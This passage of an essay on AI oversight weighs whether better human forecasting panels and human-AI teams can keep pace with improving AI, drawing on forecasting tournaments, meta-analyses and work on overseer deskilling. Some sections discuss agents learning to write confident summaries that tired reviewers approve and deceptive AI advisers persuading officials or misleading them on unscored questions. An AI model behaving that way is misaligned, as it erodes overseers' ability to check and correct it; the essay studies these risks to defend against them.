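The fourth premise is that gains in group judgment will still matter as AI improves. The main objection is that AI improves too fast for them to matter for long. A regulator could spend two years choosing and training a panel, and a new model could outperform it in the month the panel starts work. If an overseer's success depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the AI, as in the Elo model, a one-time gain for people only delays the point at which AI outpaces them.

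Forecasting is the best place to test this objection, because people and AI systems have answered the same questions since 2024 and the outcomes show who was closer.

### People and bots on the same questions

The online forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, which are AI systems that look up news about a question and submit a forecast without human help. It compares the best bots with its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their excellent records and clear explanations. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 round, in which ten Pros and the bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus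 chose the ten best bots based on their results on other questions. For yes-or-no questions, it used each team's median forecast.

The score for each question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots say 70 percent, the Pros say 80 percent and the event happens, the bots score −13. If it does not happen, they score +41, because they gave the actual outcome 30 percent and the Pros gave it only 20. Zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score for all six seasons:

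| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If every question had been yes-or-no, the score for the second quarter of 2025 would mean the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18 percent lower than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference would be 0.3 percent. That season's p-value is 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much by chance about 94 times in 100.

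This doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, because the p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. The bots could still be somewhat behind, or already ahead. Their improvement since spring could also easily be chance (p = 0.784), and it wasn't steady, since they fell further behind in the first half of 2025. The questions change every season, which makes it risky to infer a trend from six data points.

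The best individual people still had an edge in summer 2026, when four of the ten Pros outscored every bot and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. The Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, looked closer, with bots holding five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, now considers them close. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, but the leaderboard supports the change of view.

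### A human baseline from 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its results are more consistent with equal accuracy (p = 0.41) than those of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p-values between 0.14 and 0.16).

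Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often call for judgment about one-off events. Earlier in the year, superforecasters had led the nearest AI system on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. On that scale, always guessing 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 with little updating, and that they worked largely alone, even though teamwork was one of the most effective methods in the Good Judgment Project. The institute has to extrapolate statistically from those predictions to compare them with newer AI systems, and agrees that this becomes less reliable over time.

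Good Judgment also thinks the answers to many of the questions are too easy to look up. One "market" question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which calls for climate data more than political judgment. Some AI systems may also be copying market prices. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. If a system only repeats the market price, a regulator learns nothing from it and gets no warning when the market is wrong.

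Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions as evidence that superforecasters add something. The AI system did about as well as the market, on which it relied heavily. Before the cut of September 2025, superforecasters kept their forecast of a cut at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90. The superforecasters were right, but moving from 92 to 100 percent improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.006, and a single decision is little evidence of skill.

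ForecastBench also favours people in one respect, because it compares a single AI system with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. A reader pointed this out in a comment on an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute.

Metaculus avoids several of these problems because its Pros forecast live, can discuss the questions, and compete as a team against another team. In its July reply, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead on Metaculus to support its case. Metaculus later published its spring and summer results, which showed almost no lead. But Metaculus's questions still resolve within months, and it scores only the forecasts that stand when a question closes, so it doesn't measure how well people update over a longer period.

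The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results yet. Good Judgment expects this round to have the same flaw as the last one if the superforecasters again work mostly alone. For now, the evidence supports rough parity between AI and superforecasters on short-range questions, not a clear AI lead.

Even if AI forecasts are only as accurate as human ones, they are far cheaper and faster. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources and gave an estimate of 7 percent in five minutes, for $8. Preseen's system estimated 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10 percent. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would cost tens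 of thousands of dollars and take weeks. A regulator could put a thousand questions to the AI system for about $8,000, but could afford a human panel only for its most important decisions.

### How many months a gain is worth

Dividing a human gain by AI's yearly improvement gives the years of AI progress that the gain offsets. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the best language models' Brier scores on ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 a year, on a 0-to-1 scale and after adjusting for difficulty. At that rate, a new method that improves a human panel's score by 0.01 would offset 0.01/0.016 = 0.625 years of AI progress, or seven to eight months.

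The same reasoning gives the time until AI catches up. Suppose people lead by L, gain g once from a better method, and improve by a further h each year, while AI improves by r each year. AI catches up after

(L + g) / (r − h) years

In the 2025 results, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, so the human lead, L, was 0.020. With no human improvement, that lead would last 15 months. A one-time gain of 0.01 would extend it to between 22 and 23 months. If people also kept improving by 0.004 a year, it would last 30 months. Because steady improvement extends the lead so much, a regulator should probably keep revising its methods instead of paying for one training course.

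If AI is already ahead, the gain helps less. A panel that trails by 0.02 and improves by 0.01 still trails by 0.01, as it did seven or eight months earlier.

This conversion assumes that the gain and the rate use the same Brier scale and come from questions of similar difficulty. Probability training improved scores by about 0.02 in the Good Judgment Project, which converts to 15 months. But forecasters there started at 0.21, so the training cut their error by about a tenth. If it cut error by the same proportion from the best model's 0.101, the gain would be only about 0.01, or seven or eight months. Nobody knows which estimate is right, because no experiment has tested the training on ForecastBench questions.

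AI must also keep improving at the same rate. The institute's linear projection put parity in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The announcement came in July, somewhat early but well within the range. The trend cannot continue for long, because a score of 0.081 that fell by 0.016 a year would reach zero in about five years, and no forecaster can predict every random event.

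The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because they think the remaining error is mostly unavoidable. If they are right, a good human panel would stay competitive with AI indefinitely. But the best panels would also have little room to improve, so the strategy would have to find its gains among ordinary committees. Alexander, who quotes the prediction on Astral Codex Ten, expects one or two more years of results to settle whether it is right.

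Metaculus uses a different scale, on which AI models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Alexander estimated that in July 2026 the best bots scored about 31 points and the Pros 36, a gap of five to six months. Metaculus has also found that good software that guides a model through research and combines its answers is worth about nine months of progress in the models themselves. A human method worth seven or eight months of AI progress is therefore similar to the advantage AI forecasting companies get from their own engineering.

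Whether that is enough depends on when the important decisions come. It helps a regulator that must rule on a dangerous model this spring, but adds little to a ruling three years away. The calculation also assumes that the regulator could use an AI forecast instead. If the regulator suspects that the available AI systems are deceptive, its alternative to a trained panel is an untrained one, so the gain from training does not shrink as AI improves.

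### When AI can build the tools itself

The objection to building AI-assisted methods now is that a later AI system could build them in a fraction of the time. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) largely accepts this. According to the paper, weak language models were the main obstacle to useful reasoning tools two years earlier. By 2026 many such tools could run on existing models, but nobody had put in the work to develop them. As AI takes over more design, engineering and experimentation, anyone with a large computing budget will be able to buy that work.

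An invented example shows how little an early start might then be worth. Suppose a team needs 18 months to build a tool that traces where claims come from, but two years from now automated research could build it in one month. Starting now would finish the tool in month 18, while waiting would finish it in month 25, so the early start gains seven months of use. Those months could matter a great deal if the most dangerous decisions fall within them, which is why Forethought still wants serious investment before the tools become very easy to build.

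Forethought expects other constraints, including computing power and trust, to slow progress once development is easy. Automated research may need a lot of computing power, which would favour rich companies and governments. Good tools won't help unless the right people trust them enough to use them, and people may come to rely on a mediocre tool before a better one exists.

The bottleneck that affects human judgment most is what Forethought calls ground truth, a way to tell whether a tool's answers are good. AI systems have become good at coding partly because developers can run the code and see whether it works. Similarly, they can eventually score forecasts. But when a tool is meant to clarify a confused moral or strategic question, its users may prefer a satisfying answer to a correct one. Training on their ratings would then make the tool more persuasive without making it more truthful,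 and the developers might not notice.

People can supply the missing standard by judging the answers themselves. As automation makes the rest of the work cheaper, their time becomes a larger part of the cost. This partly reverses the objection, since faster AI would make careful human judgment scarcer relative to everything else. But a trained panel may not supply a good standard for the questions Forethought is concerned with, which never resolve, because the evidence that training and teamwork improve judgment comes from questions whose answers later became known.

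Some preparation takes calendar time that later AI cannot easily shorten. Forethought suggests collecting examples of wise decisions and recording researchers' internal discussions while they work. It also suggests training language models only on text from before a certain date, so that developers could test forecasting methods on historical questions whose answers the models don't know. Forethought gives reasons for choosing among projects but does not estimate when research will be automated or how much these preparations would help.

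### A test for work that lasts

Lukas Finnveden, who wrote the 2024 Forethought essay on AI and epistemics, proposed two conditions for durable work. It should address a problem that more computing power won't solve by default and that industry doesn't already have strong incentives to solve. The first condition draws on the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake methods designed for a particular task. The second excludes work on which companies already spend heavily, such as making AI agents more capable in general.

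Finnveden thought two kinds of project met both conditions. One was to test which arguments and which ways of dividing up a problem help people reach the truth when answers are hard to verify. The other was to use AI to write and resolve many forecasting questions, which would provide data for training and testing.

The second example already looks less durable than it did in 2024. ForecastBench generates many of its questions automatically, and several companies now compete to build AI forecasters because accurate ones can make money in markets. Forethought itself now says there is probably enough investor interest in forecasting tools. A project that passes the test one year can therefore fail it two years later.

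Applied to some of the work a regulator might fund, the test gives roughly these answers, though each is a matter of judgment:

| Work | Would more computing power solve the problem anyway? | Does industry already have a reason to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that guides a model through a forecast | Largely | Yes |
| Training the regulator's staff in probability | No, but better AI forecasts may make it less useful | Little |
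| Experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth | Probably not | Some, among AI companies that need human checks |
| A record of expert decisions on hard cases, with reasons | No, because somebody has to collect it | Some |
| Independent scores for AI advisers on the regulator's own questions | No | Little |

Training staff satisfies both conditions fairly well but can still lose its value if a cheaper substitute appears, which the test doesn't account for. The test therefore has to be used together with the conversion into months. Scoring AI advisers seems likely to keep its value longer, since a regulator needs the scores more as it relies more on the advisers.

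### A human market against a crowd of models

One reply to the objection is that a live human market can still beat a crowd of language models. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) compared 15 models with Manifold, a play-money prediction market. To make the comparison fair, Douven used the market price on the date each model's training data ended. On 208 questions, the average of all the models had an error score of 0.266, while the market price of August 2025, the latest of those dates, had 0.132. Every individual model had 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's error.

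This result supports human groups less than it seems to, because Douven told the models to answer from memory without searching the web. Their average was slightly worse than always guessing 50 percent. The bots that nearly matched the Metaculus Pros, by contrast, could read the news. Douven's result shows that traders who react to news and to one another beat models with a fixed memory, but it can't show whether those traders would beat current AI forecasters.

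The study is more informative about how to combine AI systems. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the plain average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313, while a formula with weights fitted to earlier questions scored 0.241 (lower is better). The formula's weights correlated at 0.48 with how much a model's errors differed from the others', and were almost unrelated to the model's accuracy. Low error correlation therefore helps groups of AI systems, as it does groups of people.

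Adding more AI systems does not guarantee that benefit, so an institution that wants a good AI crowd still has to choose which systems to include. Wilson reports that in summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots on Metaculus scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the top ten. Weak bots probably lowered the median, and many bots ran on the same few models.

### Questions without an answer key

A second reply is that many oversight questions never resolve, so parity on ForecastBench doesn't carry over to them. AI companies also can't easily train a system on such questions, which is the ground-truth problem Forethought describes.

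In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1 percent and 2.2 percent. Alexander, whose movement is putting money and effort into such a treaty, set the forecasts aside as outside the range of questions on which AI forecasters have proved reliable. There is some basis for this, since AI experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament. But Alexander admits that it looks bad to urge others to trust AI forecasts and then reject the first unwelcome one.

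The questions that matter most for oversight have no answer key, so nobody has shown that AI has overtaken people on them. For the same reason, nobody has shown that better human panels answer them more accurately, and we don't know whether people answer them well at all.

A regulator has a reason to keep both a human panel and an AI system. When nobody can score the answers, a disagreement between the two is at least a sign that someone should look harder. The disagreement is informative only if the panel forms its view before it sees the AI system's answer.

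### Choosing which AI to trust

A third reply is that people must still decide which AI system to rely on. They could ask another AI system to choose, but then they would have to decide whether to trust that one. Forethought raises the same problem with tools that evaluate other tools, because small errors in the first tool might grow as later tools build on it.

On questions that resolve, people can choose by looking at the record, although this takes more data than one might expect. Suppose a regulator compares two AI advisers on the same questions. If d is the true difference between their average Brier scores, and s is the standard deviation of the difference from one question to the next, it needs roughly

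(1.96 × s / d)²

questions before a difference of that size stands out from chance. With s at 0.15, a difference of 0.04 takes about 54 questions and a difference of 0.01 takes about 864. As AI advisers become more alike, it therefore gets much harder to tell which is best, and companies may replace both before enough questions have resolved. In spring 2026 nearly 300 questions were too few to separate the top ten bots on Metaculus from one another, as Wilson found.

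If the advisers are that close, choosing the slightly worse one does little harm. The danger is an adviser that does well on scored questions but misleads its users on unscored ones, perhaps because its developer has an interest in the answer. A scoreboard would not reveal those misleading answers. Forethought recommends tools whose workings outsiders can audit, so people can settle disputes about trustworthiness by inspecting what a system did.

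This reply shows that some human judgment remains necessary, but perhaps not much. A few capable evaluators might choose the AI systems for a whole government. The reply is therefore a stronger reason to invest in those evaluators than to train every official to forecast.

### When organisation beats a stronger reasoner

Better organisation can also help in ways that a more capable AI system cannot. A group may fail because its members reason badly, or because the facts never reach the person who decides. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) separated these two causes in experiments with groups of AI agents. Han defines an institution as the rules that determine who sees which information, which reports the group accepts, and how it records what it knows.

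In one puzzle, the agents had to find the right answer among 12 options using 16 clue cards, each of which ruled something out. No agent saw enough cards to solve it alone. In the organised groups, agents copied their clues into a standard form, a check compared each copy with the original card, and a shared table combined the accepted clues. Groups of three agents were right 26 percent of the time when each agent saw two cards, and 96 percent of the time when each saw four. Four agents who covered all 16 cards without overlap were always right.

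Han then compared small models organised in this way (8 billion parameters) with larger ones (70 billion) that made the same number of attempts without being organised. The small models were right 58 percentage points more often. In another puzzle, several reports repeated the same wrong clue, so voting and open debate preserved the mistake. Small models that checked each report against the original record beat the larger ones by 68 points.

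These are small artificial puzzles that Han designed so that poor organisation would be the obstacle. No people took part, so we can't infer from the size of the advantage how much a ministry would gain. The principle is still sound, because no reasoner can use a fact that it never receives. If the regulator's security engineer knows how outsiders broke the previous model but never tells anyone, a more capable AI adviser will not make up for the missing information.

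Han also found that organisation helped little when nobody could check the reports, and that it lost its advantage when a stronger model could do the same work directly. A regulator whose staff know facts that aren't written down can therefore expect a lasting benefit from getting those facts to decision-makers. But much of that benefit may disappear if an AI system can already read every test log, email and incident report.

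## What people gain and lose by working with AI tools

Hybrid teams, in which people and AI systems produce one judgment together, often do no better than the AI system would do alone. The usual reply to the worry about being outpaced by AI is that people will use it too, but this depends on hybrid teams doing better. On this view, a regulator whose AI forecaster is as good as its best panel doesn't have to choose between them, because its staff can consult the system, question its answers and then decide.

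### What a hybrid team has to beat

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards for human-AI teams. A team shows "augmentation" if it does better than people alone, and "synergy" if it does better than both people alone and AI alone.

People working with an AI system can easily do better than they would alone but worse than the system would alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent of the time with advice from an AI system. The advice improved their accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they were still four points less accurate than the system alone, which was right 73 percent of the time.

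The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose people accept the AI's answer on a share f of the reviews and keep their own answer on the rest, with no sense of which is right. Their accuracy in percent is then

f × 73 + (1 − f) × 55

which can never exceed 73. With f at 0.78 it comes to 69. The team's result is therefore what one would expect from people who followed the AI about four times in five, more or less at random. To beat the AI, they would have had to keep their own answers mainly on the reviews that it got wrong.

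People can sometimes tell when to trust an AI system. In the same experiment, people identified birds in pictures with 81 percent accuracy alone, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. Choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's would have given an accuracy between 73 and 81 percent, so these people must have had some idea of when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than an AI system at a task are also better at spotting its mistakes.

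The right standard depends on what the regulator could do instead. If it could safely leave a decision to the AI system, a hybrid team is worth having only if it shows synergy. If the law requires a person to decide, or the regulator suspects the system is deceptive, then AI alone isn't an option and augmentation is enough.

### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by their typical spread. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner did better alone. Teams beat the stronger partner by 0.46 when that was the human, but fell short of it by 0.54 when it was the AI. This is a problem for a strategy that has to last, because AI becomes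 the stronger partner on more tasks as it improves.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, makes it harder to hope that language models have solved the problem. It covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, teams fell 0.35 short of whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, or 0.20 short when outlying experiments were excluded.

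AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so the 0.53 estimate may be somewhat too high. The shortfall against the better partner showed no clear sign of a similar pattern. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of its experiments probably used models that are no longer current.

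In the largest forecasting trial, people benefited from AI, but the trial could not show synergy. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts from 991 people on six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights on the last day of 2023. Some people could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened. A control group got a much weaker model that did not provide forecasts.

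Both GPT-4 groups had smaller errors than the control group, by 24 percent with the careful assistant and 28 percent with the biased one. Oddly, the biased assistant helped as much as the careful one, though it was deliberately designed to be bad. Much of this similarity is due to a question about Bitcoin's computing power, which many people answered far too low and the biased assistant happened to push them up. Without that question, the careful assistant cut errors by 41 percent and the biased one by 29 percent.

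The control group had some AI help, so the trial did not compare hybrid teams with people alone. It also did not compare them with GPT-4 Turbo alone. Schoenegger and colleagues note that any human contribution would be temporary if forecasting followed the pattern of chess, where a person could improve on a computer's play from about 1994 to 2004, but not afterwards.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a tournament from the autumn of 2025 that tested people and also AI models working without human help. They ranked 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they expected each to raise. All of them read the same short, anonymous summaries while fundraising was still under way. The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the final result, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance.

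The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best of three investors with business-school training scored 0.45, and the combined ranking of 346 managers scored 0.19. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's produced a score of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone.

This was a calculation after the fact, and nobody discussed anything with Gemini. It does show how different two forecasters must be before averaging helps. If their rankings have a correlation of c with each other, an equal mix of the two scores roughly

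(0.74 + 0.45) / √(2 + 2c)

The reported 0.67 implies that c was about 0.58. The mix would have beaten Gemini only if c had been below about 0.29, so the investor was too similar to the model to make up for being less accurate.

The managers did better by another measure. Their five favourite projects raised 85 percent as much as the five that raised the most, about level with the stronger models. The best investor's five raised 50 percent. An overseer who needs to find the few most dangerous systems may care more about the top of a ranking than the rest of it. But one project raised over a third of all the money, so this measure depends heavily on a few lucky or unlucky picks.

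People and AI can do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order, starting from a conventional optimisation program's recommendation. When a language model revised the recommendation before they saw it, they outperformed both people without the language model and the language model without people, by about 10 percent over the better of the two.

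Dividing the work may be another route to synergy. In a 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The comparison was exploratory, and the tasks that people chose to divide may already have suited teamwork. A regulator could have the AI system handle the test logs and staff handle the interviews, instead of asking both for a verdict on everything.

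### Who benefits

An average can hide large differences between people. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, describes a pilot study in Berkeley with 26 teams of three, of which 14 had access to a language model. Each team forecast ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each member gave a personal probability. Ming then sorted the people with AI access by how they had used it. Their average Brier scores, on the 0-to-1 scale, were:

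| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket's own price | – | 0.035 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |

People who had AI scored about 0.135 on average, slightly better than people without it and far worse than the models alone, which is broadly consistent with the meta-analyses. But nine people with AI did better than any of the four models, and nine others did worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time.

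Ming found that the successful nine scored higher on intellectual humility, curiosity and seeing things from another person's perspective. Intelligence predicted accuracy among people who worked without AI, but not among people with AI access. If a larger study confirms this, a regulator could select and train people for such work.

The result should be tested in that larger study because nobody assigned people to a style of working, so those who reasoned with the AI may have done well for other reasons. Their lead over the average model could also be chance (p = 0.06). Teammates worked together on the same questions, but the study treats them as independent, which makes its results look more certain than they are. People who adopted the AI's answers also scored almost twice as badly as the AI, which is strange. Either they copied selectively and chose badly, or the categories don't closely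 describe how people worked.

### When everyone asks the same model

Even if an AI system makes each member of a committee more accurate, it can make the committee less accurate. Suppose ten of the regulator's staff estimate how many weeks outsiders will need to break a model's safeguards. Each is typically off by six weeks, and their errors are independent. An AI adviser is typically off by four weeks. The staff could ignore it, or each could average its estimate with their own, or they could work alone and count the AI's estimate as an eleventh opinion:

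| Use of the AI | One person's typical error | Typical error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| Everyone averages its estimate with their own | 3.6 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| It counts as an eleventh opinion | 6.0 weeks | 1.8 weeks |

When everyone consults the adviser, each person's error falls by 40 percent, but the error in the group's average grows, because everyone has absorbed the adviser's error and averaging cannot remove it. If the adviser's typical error were below about 3.3 weeks, the group's average would improve too. An agency that checked only whether its individual officials were improving would not notice whether the group's average had become better or worse.

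Something like this may have happened in the forecasting trial with 991 people. With the Bitcoin question excluded, people using the biased assistant had individual errors about 30 percent smaller than the control group's, but the error of their median forecast was nearly twice as large (0.28 compared with 0.15). With the careful assistant, the median forecast's error fell to 0.11. The researchers had not planned to exclude a question, and with all six included, the biased assistant's group had the best median. They conclude that a shared assistant does not consistently harm the crowd's forecast. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites another study in which AI advice improved individual accuracy but harmed the wisdom of the crowd.

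Replacing the people with more copies of the AI doesn't help either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had juries of copies of one language model vote on which of two answers was better. The correlation between jurors' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 among copies of MiniMax models. By the formula for correlated errors, five jurors are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones at a correlation of 0.95, and to 1.3 at a correlation of 0.7.

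The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 percent of the time alone and 48.2 percent of the time as a jury of five copies. Under the jury theorem, five independent voters of the single model's accuracy would have been right about 43 percent of the time. The jury's accuracy stayed close to the single model's because the copies mostly cast the same vote. Juries that mixed models from different companies also gained less than independent voters would have. People who consult one model are not copies of it, so their errors will be less alike than the copies' errors.

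The obvious remedy is to collect people's judgments before they see the AI's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a simple version for yes-or-no decisions. One person and an AI system decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

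h² + 2h(1 − h)m

The first term covers the cases where both people would be right, and the second covers those where only one would be right and the AI sides with that person. If h is 0.7 and m is 0.8, the procedure is right 83 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for a majority of three people and 80 percent for the AI alone. But people who are right 70 percent of the time improve on the AI only if it is right less than about 84 percent of the time. With an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, the procedure is right 87 percent of the time.

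Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on six existing sets of decisions by people and machines, including two on forecasting. None of the people were working under the procedure when they made those decisions. In every set, it beat a majority vote of three people, by between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points, but did worse than the machine alone. It needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human decisions than the three-person vote.

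Making a guess before asking the AI may not be enough on its own. The Berkeley forecasters with the worst scores did this too, but they then used the AI's answer to support their guess. In the confirmation tree, a fixed rule combines the two answers, so the first person cannot explain away the AI's disagreement.

### When people lose practice

Committee members who first work alone still need to know the subject. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents, which carry out long tasks and occasionally stop for approval, and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve one request after another stop reading closely. They lose track of what the agent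 is doing and, over time, lose the skill to do the work themselves.

They also describe how training could make this worse. If a developer counts approvals as successes and trains an agent on them, the agent may learn to write the smooth, confident summaries that tired reviewers accept. The reviewers then have even less reason to look closely.

Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that people lose something even when the AI is right. Someone who accepts a correct answer without knowing the reasons for it has a reliable belief but does not understand the matter. Institutions need some members who do understand it, so that others can safely take their word for it. The argument is philosophical and offers no data, but it matters here because oversight requires understanding as well as the power to act.

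The experimental evidence that people lose skills by using AI is weaker than the argument suggests. Mitchell and colleagues rely on earlier research about automation, on developers' accounts of their own work, and on a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Ming reports a similar sign of lower mental effort in people who copied the AI's answers, but from only seven volunteers. Lower effort during a task does not establish that a skill was lost, which researchers can show only by taking the AI away and comparing its former users with people who never had it.

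Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning, based on an experiment in high-school mathematics. This supports the worry that new staff may never learn the skills they need to check an AI's work. It is weaker evidence about how quickly experienced security engineers lose their skills. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis does not settle the matter either, because its estimates do not cover whether people keep their skills.

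Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but a regulator can't use it to predict whether its reviewers will lose 2 percent of their accuracy or 20 percent.

The size of any decline in people's accuracy matters a great deal. If the people in the confirmation tree went from 70 to 60 percent accuracy while the AI stayed at 80, the procedure's accuracy would fall from 83 percent, which is better than the AI alone, to 74 percent, which is worse than it.

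Mitchell and colleagues propose regular practice without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and enforced breaks. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. They have not tested any of these measures. Planted errors look like the easiest place to start, because they measure lapses in review as well as discouraging them. A reviewer who has begun to miss three errors in ten has only a 3 percent chance of catching ten planted ones in a row. The results can still overstate how well reviewers catch errors if the planted ones are easier to spot than the agent's own.

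Ming tried a different remedy on a small scale, giving another 30 people a weak model that asked questions and withheld answers. Thirty percent of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21 percent of those with ordinary models, a difference that could easily be chance. The people who would otherwise have copied answers did about as well as people without AI. Almost everyone disliked the question-asking model, with satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much. An agency that lets its staff choose may therefore not get the safer design.

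### When the AI steers its users

Even a skilled, attentive official can be talked into a mistake. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. In written conversations, they shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

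AI tools could also persuade people less openly. For example, a chatbot that an official uses to draft emails could slip in a remark against a regulation whenever the subject came up. The experiment with debaters doesn't show how much such remarks would shift the official's views over several weeks.

The result is more directly relevant when an official asks an AI adviser whether to release a model, because a deceptive system would try to influence that decision.

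Still, the result concerns opinions on policy, which people may know little about and have no duty to get right. It does not show that AI would mislead an expert about a technical question. A change of opinion can also be an improvement if the arguments are good. The danger is that an official who finds an argument convincing may have no independent way to tell whether it is true.

One proposed defence is to have a second AI system argue the other side. The debate experiment with human judges showed that this can make people more accurate where a single adviser does not, but the experiment did not include a system with its own reasons to deceive.

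Recording a judgment before consulting the AI takes less effort, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it to keep people from anchoring on the AI's answer. No trial has tested it as a defence against persuasion, but it would at least make the AI's influence visible. An agency could compare each official's estimates before and after the conversation. It could then check whether the changes brought officials closer to the truth on questions that later resolve, and whether the changes consistently favoured the company that built the AI on the rest.

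## Whether institutions would adopt the tools in time

The fifth premise is that institutions will adopt both simple methods and more elaborate tools early enough to matter. An official needs only a minute to write down a judgment before asking the AI, but somebody has to make this part of the agency's routine.

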